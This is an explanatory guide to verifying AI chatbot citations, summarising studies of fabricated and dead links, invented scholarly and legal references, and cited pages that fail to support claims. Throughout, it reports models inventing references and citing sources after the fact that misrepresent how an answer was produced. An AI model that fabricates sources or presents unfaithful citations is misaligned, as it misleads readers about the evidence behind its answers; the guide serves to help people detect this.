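Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, and between 3% and 13% counted as fabricated. Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. But the agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share than six of the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents combine the addresses of pages they have read into plausible new ones, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has opened. They could not confirm this from outside.

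Gemini's agent cited an average of 113 links per report, of which about 15 were fabricated and about six were stale. OpenAI's agent cited an average of 41, of which one or two were fabricated and about three were stale.

A long list of links is not a sign of quality. On ExpertQA, GPT-5.1 produced 46 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 11, of which 4.2% were dead. These figures don't show that citing more sources causes more failures, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced fewer links than GPT-5.1 (28 per question) but a slightly higher share of them were dead (9.4%).

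The share of dead links also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology across the three models. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where GPT-5.1's was 7.1% and Gemini's was 5.3%. The researchers point out that medical websites often move or withdraw pages as guidelines change. These figures cover dead links of both kinds, and the paper gives no separate fabrication rates for ExpertQA. The program took the links from the search data that came with each answer, so some may be pages the model found but did not cite.

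### Whether the fabrication rate is a minimum

Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates conservative lower bounds, but their method doesn't justify that. If a real page went offline and the archive never saved it, the program counts its address as fabricated, which makes the rate too high. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, although they say in the methods section that archive gaps make the rate too low.

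How much this matters depends on how complete the archive is. If it holds a share *c* of the real pages that have since died, then

fabricated links = dead links − (stale links ÷ *c*)

The published rates assume that *c* is 1. If the archive had saved 80% of those pages, the rate for Gemini's agent would fall only from 13.3% to 12.0% (18.5 − 5.2 ÷ 0.8). The rate for OpenAI's agent would fall from 3.5% to just under 2%, or to about zero if the archive had saved 65%. The correction doesn't change the rates for the four OpenAI models with no stale links. The archive had no copy of any of their roughly 110 dead links. Gaps in the archive are unlikely to explain this, so most of those addresses probably never worked.

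The program also counted failed connections as dead links, which further inflated the published rate. When the researchers reopened a sample of 600 unclear links in a full browser, about half of the 65 that had failed to connect were not dead.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The program did not count a link as dead if the website refused access, and academic publishers often refuse automated visitors. In the sample of 600, 84% of these links led only to a paywall or another barrier. The researchers counted them as "not dead", although a barrier shows only that the publisher's site works. The count would therefore miss an invented address on such a site, as well as one that redirects to a front page. The range of 3% to 13% could be too high or too low.

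### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues released their link checker as a free program called urlhealth. It gives each link one of four verdicts:

- LIVE: the page loads.
- DEAD: the website reports "not found", but the Wayback Machine has a copy.
- LIKELY_HALLUCINATED: the website reports "not found", and there is no copy.
- UNKNOWN: anything else, such as a blocked visit or a failed connection.

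The program does not compare titles, so LIVE means only that some page loaded.

In an experiment with 435 ExpertQA questions, three models could run urlhealth on their links and replace the bad ones before finishing. The paper reports that dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detailed results differ somewhat, with the DEAD and LIKELY_HALLUCINATED verdicts adding up to 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. The 0.6% for GPT-5.1 seems to leave out the likely fabrications. The improvement is large on either count, but only Gemini and Claude clearly got below 1%.

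The status of 10% of Gemini's links and about 20% of the other two models' links also remained UNKNOWN. In the browser test, 11% of 600 such links were dead, though those came from answers written without urlhealth. If the same share applied here, another one or two links in every hundred would be dead.

The model also has to act on urlhealth's results. In a preliminary trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged, and 48 fabricated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. Even a capable model can replace a dead link with another page that loads, and the experiment did not test whether the replacements supported the claims. Asking a chatbot to check its links is worthwhile, but the reader should still open the ones that matter.

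### Checking a scholarly reference

A scholarly reference usually has a title, authors, a journal, a year and an identifier. The most common identifier is the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's current web page. Medical papers often also have a number in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research.

To check that a cited paper exists, a reader can enter its DOI or PubMed number and see which paper comes up, then search for the title in PubMed, Google Scholar or Crossref, a registry of DOIs that covers all fields. Both steps are necessary because the identifier can be wrong when the title is right, and vice versa.

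| The identifier leads to | The title search finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The cited paper | The cited paper | The paper is real |
| An unrelated paper | Nothing | An invented title with a real identifier attached |
| An unrelated paper | The cited paper | A real paper with the wrong identifier |
| Nothing | The cited paper | A real paper with a broken identifier |
| Nothing | Nothing | Probably an invention; try a second index |

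An invented title is most deceptive when it comes with a real DOI, because the link opens a genuine journal article. Mallett (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, describes a test in which more than 94% of ChatGPT's fabricated references came with a DOI. Of those DOIs, 64% led to real papers on unrelated topics. A reader who clicks the link without reading the title on the page would miss the problem.

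A chatbot can also give a real paper's title with the wrong identifier. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found a model that gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A dead identifier doesn't prove that a paper is fake, either. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from AI tools of mid-2025 and found nine real papers whose DOI and link were both broken, so only a title search revealed them. Of the 641 references, 3% were entirely invented and 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail.

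Once the title matches, the next step is to compare the authors, journal and year with the database record. The author list needs the most attention. Among the references that Topaz and colleagues could trace by both title and identifier, the journal was right in 97% and the year in 96%, but the author list was right in only 52%. The models typically named the first author correctly and invented the rest. It is best to copy all the details from the database instead of the chatbot's answer.

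The search has to find the paper itself. A title that appears only in another article's bibliography may be invented, because fabricated references have begun to appear in published articles. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

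### Invented references from 2023 to 2026

The first systematic counts of invented references tested models answering without web search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which William Walters and Esther Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. In another 2023 study, cited in *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, GPT-3.5 invented 47% of 115 medical references, and only 7% of the 115 were both real and accurate.

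Little had changed by GPT-4o, according to a study published in November 2025 and described by Mallett. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia had the model write six literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions. Of its 176 references, 35 (20%) were fabricated, 64 were real but contained errors, and 77 (44%) were entirely correct. The "more than half" fabricated in the headline of Mallett's article includes the real references with errors. Fabrication rates varied widely by topic. Rao and colleagues, who also cite the study, give rates of 6% for depression and 28% to 29% for two less-studied conditions, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder.

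By 2026 the results depended heavily on the task and on whether the model could search. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models, without web access, passages from biomedical papers with one reference missing and asked for the complete reference. Overall, the models invented 55% of their responses. The five models released in 2026 invented 35%, and no model got every detail right in more than 55% of its responses. The test was demanding because 50 of the 69 passages had originally carried a fabricated reference, so a suitable paper may not have existed.

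Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in that test, 10%, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of the references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13%. A low fabrication rate can come from caution as well as from knowledge. A refusal is still better for the reader than an invented reference, because the reader doesn't go looking for a paper that doesn't exist.

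Models do better when they can choose the papers themselves. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked it for 20 relevant references for each, again without search. They matched 78% of the references to real papers when the model used little reasoning and 85% when it used more. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12% to 7%, and the rest were possible matches.

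Web search reduces fabrication further but doesn't eliminate it. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) tested the paid version of ChatGPT, which could search the web but didn't have to, with questions based on 70 orthopaedic recommendations. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 7% were fabricated and 49% were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no errors. The researchers didn't record when ChatGPT searched, and they counted any study missing from PubMed as fabricated, so the true fabrication rate for searched answers could be lower.

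Longer lists also seem more likely to contain invented references. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, found no invented references when they asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for ten papers on a cardiology topic. When they asked for lists of 11 to 22, ten of the references (17%) were invented, all of them after the eleventh place. The sample is small and covers one specialty, but the result is a reason to ask for a short list and request more if necessary.

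Tools that draw their references from a scholarly database avoid much of the problem. In a test of six AI tools by Aljamaan (2024), Elicit and SciSpace, which are built for literature searches, gave almost no invented details, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had the worst score. Anyone who mainly wants papers to read is better off starting with such a tool or PubMed than with a general chatbot.

A correct answer is no reason to trust its references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 performed at expert level on a postgraduate orthopaedics examination, but a third of the references it gave were fabricated or misrepresented. The problem affected right and wrong answers alike.

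### When a search finds nothing

A search can also fail when the source exists. The title may contain a typing error, or the work may be a book, a report or a paper in a language that the index covers poorly. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) looked for invented references in research on computing education and began with 464 suspicious ones, of which only 30 were confirmed as inventions after checking by hand.

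Automatic checkers can mistake real references for fabricated ones on a large scale. The first version of a study of AI survey papers reported that 17% of references were fabricated. Its correction, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), used the papers' source files and found that the share was about 0.14%. Most of the supposed fabrications came from how the software had extracted and classified the references.

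Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 71 of them sound and 33 with problems. Each checker wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. RefChecker caught the most problems, 32 of 33, but it also flagged 36 sound references. At those rates, it would flag about 54 references in a list of 100 with seven invented ones, and only about one in eight of those flagged would be invented. These checkers can narrow down what to check by hand, but their warnings are not evidence that a reference is fake.

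### Checking a court case

Invented cases have caused trouble in court since at least 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the *Guardian*, describes how a senior British crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in a High Court dispute. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

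For American cases, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends Citation Lookup, a free tool on CourtListener. A legal citation usually gives the volume and page where a decision appears, and the tool uses these to open the decision. The reader should then compare the names of the parties, the court and the date, because an invented case can carry the volume and page of a real one. The tool handles one citation at a time, so each case in an answer needs its own search. If it finds nothing, the reader should also search for the names of the parties, since no database holds every decision. Cases from other countries need a database that covers their courts, such as BAILII for Britain and Ireland.

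Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with invented material. The list had 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin says a case generally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the list leaves out mere accusations and fakes that nobody noticed.

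New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, "all things considered". Other errors in legal answers may not have fallen as much. Hicks warns that AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't make, or rely on a decision that a court has since set aside. Citation Lookup would find the cited case in either situation and show no sign of a problem.

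## Checking that the source says what the answer claims

A link can open the right page, with the right title and author, but the page may not contain what the answer attributes to it. This failure is now much more common than a missing source. When Fan and colleagues gave two leading models research questions with web search on, about 7% of the models' claims had a nonexistent or wrongly identified source. The source did not support the claim in 30% of cases for one model and 52% for the other. Finding these failures takes longer than trying a link, because someone has to read the page.

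### How to check a sentence

The first step is to split the sentence into its individual claims, since the page may support only some of them. Each claim should make sense on its own, which means replacing a word like "it" with the name it stands for.

The next step is to find the passage. The browser's search function works best with something the source would have to contain, such as a surname or a figure, since the answer has probably reworded everything else. If searching for "7%" finds nothing, "seven per cent" may work. Many links in Google's AI Overviews jump straight to a highlighted passage, but the text around it is worth reading too, because an important condition or date may be a sentence or two away.

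The reader then compares the claim with the passage on five points: subject, number, date, scope and strength. Suppose a page contains this made-up sentence: "In a 2023 survey of nurses in Ohio, 30% said they were thinking of leaving their jobs." An answer could distort it in any of these ways:

| What changed | The answer's version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | In 2023, 30% of doctors in Ohio were thinking of leaving their jobs | Absent |
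| Number | In 2023, 40% of nurses in the Ohio survey were thinking of leaving their jobs | Contradicted |
| Date | In 2025, 30% of nurses in Ohio were thinking of leaving their jobs | Absent |
| Scope | In 2023, 30% of American nurses were thinking of leaving their jobs | Absent |
| Strength | In 2023, 30% of nurses in Ohio had decided to leave their jobs | Absent |

An unsupported claim is contradicted if it conflicts with something on the page, and absent otherwise. Only the version with the wrong number conflicts with the survey. Nothing on the page rules out the other four versions, and they are easy to miss because the reader finds "30%" and "leaving their jobs" there and sees nothing that looks wrong.

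*CompareDR* (2026), a test of deep research reports, has checking rules for several less clear-cut cases. A source that supports only one part of a claim gives partial support. Two sources can support a claim together, as long as nobody has to fill in a missing step. Figures measured under different conditions do not contradict each other. If a page won't open, the claim is unchecked, not contradicted. If another page supports the claim, the claim may well be true, but the original citation has still failed.

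### A worked example

Fan and colleagues' example about SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, is a good one to work through. A model wrote that SimpleQA "gathers challenging fact-seeking questions that cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the 2024 paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the model identified it correctly. The sentence contains four atomic claims:

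1. SimpleQA consists of fact-seeking questions.
2. The questions are challenging.
3. The questions cover diverse topics.
4. The questions cover time-sensitive knowledge.

The fourth claim is the most specific, so it is a sensible one to check first. Searching the paper for "time" leads to a requirement that "reference answers should not change over time". A reference answer is the one in the answer key, so the test's designers meant to exclude questions like "Who is the prime minister?", which contradicts the fourth claim. Fan and colleagues raised no objection to the other three.

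Under their test, the whole sentence fails, but a reader can keep the part about difficulty and drop the part about time. The mistake is hard to notice without opening the paper, because one might expect a test of factual knowledge to include time-sensitive questions.

### Citation precision and citation recall

To judge a system instead of a sentence, researchers repeat this check over many answers and report two shares:

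citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

The reader cannot confirm many of the answer's statements from its links when recall is low, and many of the links are a waste of time when precision is low. Both measures are needed because a system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence. Precision and recall mean something different in the CitizenQuery test of public-service questions, which compared answers with a reference answer and ignored citations.

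Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two measures and were the first to apply them to commercial AI search. They required a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. When each citation supports only part of a sentence, they counted the citations as correct only if together they support all of it. For example, the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels" might cite one page that confirms the first benefit and another that confirms the second. Both citations would count as correct, but neither would if the two pages together left something out.

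Suppose an answer has four sentences and five citations. The first is the cycling sentence with its two cited pages. The second has one citation, which supports it fully. The third has two, one that supports half the sentence and one that is irrelevant. The fourth has none. Only the first two sentences are fully supported, so recall is two out of four, or 50%. Only their three citations count, so precision is three out of five, or 60%.

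In early 2023, 34 people checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, each of which had been asked 1,450 questions. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). For recall, a sentence with three facts counted as unsupported if the pages confirmed only two.

Two years later, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems, including several deep research agents. A model split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source the system had listed, whether or not the statement cited it. This made a second measure possible:

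citation accuracy = correct citations ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = correct citations ÷ all pairs of a statement and a listed source that supports it

In the paper's illustration, an answer has seven citations, four of them correct, and there are ten supporting pairs. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Accuracy is close to Liu's precision. Thoroughness differs from recall because an answer loses marks for citing only one good page when three others on its list would have done as well, even if the reader needs only one.

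These are the results from August 2025 for the deep research agents, with GPT-5's ordinary web search for comparison:

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
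| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

The numbers are rough. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table. The figures for Perplexity also seem inconsistent. An average answer had about six citations, and at 58% accuracy three or four of them led to a supporting page, yet almost none of the answer's relevant statements had support anywhere. Both could be true only if nearly all the good citations were on statements that the model had classed as irrelevant. The model's judgments of support also agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.62 over 100 checks). The gap between GPT-5's two modes is probably too large to be caused by flaws in the method, but the smaller differences between companies mean little.

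### Two studies of Google's AI Overviews

For 40 days from 13 March 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered trending searches into Google. Their 55,393 searches produced 7,583 AI Overviews. A program split these into atomic claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the pages that the Overview cited. It gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
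|---|---|---|
| Clear: a page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague: the pages support it less directly | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m.; one page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, another the usual length |
| Ambiguous: the pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film; one page gave 2023, another 2024 |
| Incorrect: a page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the page explained that it loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
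| Omitted: no page mentions it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS; the pages named other sellers |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of the total. Omissions were about 2.6 times as common as contradictions, so a reader who only looks for conflicts between the page and the answer will miss most of the unsupported claims.

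The 11% could be too high. The program did not read social media or video pages, and about 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to 5.3%. The program also wrongly flagged claims based on live information. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims passed, compared with 95% in health, because the forecasts had changed by the time the program read the pages.

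Other features of the method make the 11% too low. A claim passed if any page the Overview cited supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The program also missed about one fact in six when it split the Overviews into separate facts, and nobody checked the ones it missed. The verdicts seem reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 out of 100.

The study also compared the credibility of each source with whether it supported the claim it was cited for. Each website had a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public. The correlation between credibility and support was about 0.045, which is close to zero. A link to Reuters suggests that the page is credible, but it hardly changes the chance that the page contains the claim, so the reader has to check both.

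A check also goes out of date quickly. When the same search produced an Overview on different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons and the set of links in 0.24%. Anyone who plans to rely on an Overview should save the text they checked.

Oumi's figures look much worse. Webb reports that 39% of the 1,609 Overviews in the February test answered the question correctly and had support for every claim. Another 52% answered correctly but contained at least one unsupported claim, and the remaining 9% were wrong. Oumi has a commercial interest in this result because it sells tools for building software that detects unsupported claims. It also used its own detector, HallOumi++, to judge the Overviews. Webb describes a manual check of the detector on only 25 accurate Overviews.

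A rate of 11% and a rate of 52% seem incompatible, but the first counts claims and the second counts answers. Suppose every claim has an 11% chance of failing and the failures are independent. An answer with seven claims then has full support with probability

0.89⁷ ≈ 0.44

so 56% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. That is close to what Oumi found. The calculation assumes that every answer has seven claims, that all claims are equally risky, and that one failure does not make another more likely.

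The data don't fit these assumptions. The Overviews in Xu's study averaged 12.9 claims, and with 13 claims the formula gives only 22% with full support. The actual share was 41.9%. Differences in length explain part of the gap, since short Overviews are more likely to have full support, but the unsupported claims must also have clustered in certain Overviews. In 64 of them, no claim had support. Oumi's Overviews averaged only three claims, and 33% of those claims lacked support. About four in ten Overviews had full support in both studies, but the share of claims without support was three times as high in Oumi's.

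The rates most likely differ because Oumi checked claims against only the highlighted passages, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages. A claim supported three paragraphs below the highlight would fail Oumi's test but pass Xu's. Oumi also used SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, while half of Xu's searches were about sport. Oumi's rate is the better guide to what readers will find if they click a link and read only the highlight, and Xu's is closer to what they would find by reading every cited page to the end.

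Between late 2025 and early 2026, Overviews became more accurate but harder to verify from their own links. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare, the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

### Questions that need specialist sources

Trending searches mostly concern things that many websites cover. HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues, asks for details from specialist sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every question instructs the chatbot to cite its sources. (In the three subjects with citations, the error rate tended to rise as the conversation went on.)

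For each of those three subjects, the researchers used 100 of the questions and checked up to five claims per answer. An automatic judge looked up each citation and read the source, including PDFs. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or the source did not support it. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checked them for software packages and functions that do not exist. A single made-up package or function failed the whole answer.

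These are the failure rates for the two models tested both with and without web search, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode and Claude Opus 4.5:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
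| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search made a large difference in research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Opus 4.5 with programming, where the rates went up slightly.

Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately for the research questions. With search, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Content failures also fell, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but they were still far more common.

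With search on, 29.6% of Opus 4.5's claims failed, and 7.0% had a bad reference. The other 22.6%, about three-quarters of the failures, correctly cited a real source that did not support the claim. For GPT-5.2, nearly nine in ten failures were of this kind. Someone who only confirmed that the papers existed would have caught about a quarter of Opus 4.5's failures and an eighth of GPT-5.2's.

Opus 4.5's lower rate may reflect the kinds of sources it cited rather than more careful reading. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT cited more research papers, which often come as PDFs that the models could not open. An encyclopedia article is easier to represent accurately than a paper the model has seen only part of. But for a question about research, the paper is usually the source the reader needs.

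### Long reports by deep research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested several models newer than those in HalluHard. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, used 14 models as deep research agents on a set of 130 research questions. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. Results for seven of the models were as follows:

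| Model | Link works | Right subject | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A quick look is reassuring because, as the middle column shows, a reader who clicks one of GPT-5.4's links will almost always find a working page on the right subject. But the page will support the claim less than half the time. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 (58.7% against 51.8%), but GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 lower than Opus 4.5.

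The method probably makes the last column look worse than it should. The automatic judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. Readers face the same ambiguity, though, because the report doesn't show which sentences a citation covers.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other actions two of the models could take for each report. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their sources fell from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still on the right subject. The researchers suspect that models with too much material mix up which fact came from which page. They tested only two models this way, but compared each with itself,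 so differences between companies can't explain the result. Claims still need checking even when an agent reports that it consulted 150 pages.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked inside three open-source deep research systems to find where the mistakes begin. In these systems, some programs search and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and a main program, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. They checked each program's sentences against the material that program had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

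- The material does not support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs.

Programs that summarised one page at a time had errors in 1% to 15% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the program that summarised all the results of a search together had errors in 62% of its sentences. A reader who needs one fact from a long document is probably safer giving the chatbot that document than asking for a survey of the whole subject.

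In AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, where the material supported the statement but the citation was missing or incomplete. So when a claim is absent from the cited page, it is worth checking the other sources cited nearby before rejecting the claim. These results come from only 20 research tasks, and the automatic judge matched human labels on 76% of 50 sampled sentences. Commercial agents may lose citations in different places.

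Developers can fix some of these problems. Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by about five percentage points by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and giving it original passages instead of rewritten notes. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a deep research agent trained with a reward that includes citation recall and precision. The judge in that training compares claims with retrieved snippets, so it could still miss a condition stated elsewhere on the page.

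### Citations that did not produce the answer

A page can support a claim even if the model never used it to write the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of what the capital of Germany is. Suppose a model that learned the answer in training also retrieves two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers from its training and then cites the first document because it matches the answer, the citation is correct but misrepresents where the answer came from, which the paper calls unfaithful. If the model instead cites the second document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is also incorrect.

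An earlier study found that up to 57% of citations in its experiments were unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a small open model. They gave it a question and five passages and asked for an answer with citations. Then they copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and asked again. The original source was still there, so a model that chose citations by meaning should still have cited it.

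On three sets of questions with passages from Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases. On a fourth set, with passages from other websites, it moved in 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan also showed that such a test can easily mislead. In one variant, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but only because they had picked passages it was already citing elsewhere in the answer. The original study had no such comparison, so its 57% may be too high. Neither figure is much evidence about today's large commercial models. But three search agents that other developers had trained by rewarding correct answers were no more faithful than the model they started from, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as answers become more accurate.

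For most purposes, a reader can ignore how the model found a citation and just check whether the page supports the claim. How it was found matters more when the claim is disputed. A model that generates an answer first and then searches for a supporting page can skip pages that contradict it, so a correct citation doesn't show that the answer reflects the evidence on both sides.

The experiment also illustrates a mistake people can make when they search a page for a phrase, which is to accept the page because it contains the right words. When asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited that summary instead, although it still had nothing to do with the film.

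## Judging whether the source deserves belief

A cited page can exist, support the claim and still be wrong. When NewsGuard asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Copilot repeated a false claim and cited an AmigoNews.net article with "8M Sign Petition" in its headline. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that French investigators had linked the site to a network of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees. A reader who opened the link would have found that the headline matched the false answer. Readers also need to know who runs the site and whether an independent source reports the same thing.

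### Lateral reading and the four moves

Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it to see what others say about it. The name comes from the row of browser tabs a fact-checker opens beside the original page. A website's owners choose its name, logo and "About" page, but they have much less control over what others publish about them.

*SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) turns this habit into four steps. The first is to stop before reading and ask whether the website is familiar and what its reputation is. Stopping again also helps if the reader has drifted into side questions during the check.

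The second step is to investigate the source, which should take about a minute. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield recommends searching for the site's address followed by "wikipedia", as in "aclu.org wikipedia". The aim is to learn what the publisher knows about the subject and what it stands to gain. A dairy industry video about the benefits of milk may be accurate, but viewers should know who made it.

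If the source looks weak, it is often quicker to go to the third step, finding better coverage. For example, if an article from a "Save the Koalas Foundation" says that koalas are extinct, readers don't need to research the foundation, because a search for the claim will show whether established news outlets and experts agree.

The last step is to trace the claim, quotation or picture to its original context. Caulfield has students do this with a report that chocolate improves memory. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, linked to a news article, which linked to the research paper. The paper's highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate.

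Few answers need all four steps. Recognising the publisher may be enough for a casual question, while a figure that someone plans to act on is worth tracing to its original source.

### The evidence for lateral reading

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, they compared articles on bullying from two American groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors and had 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

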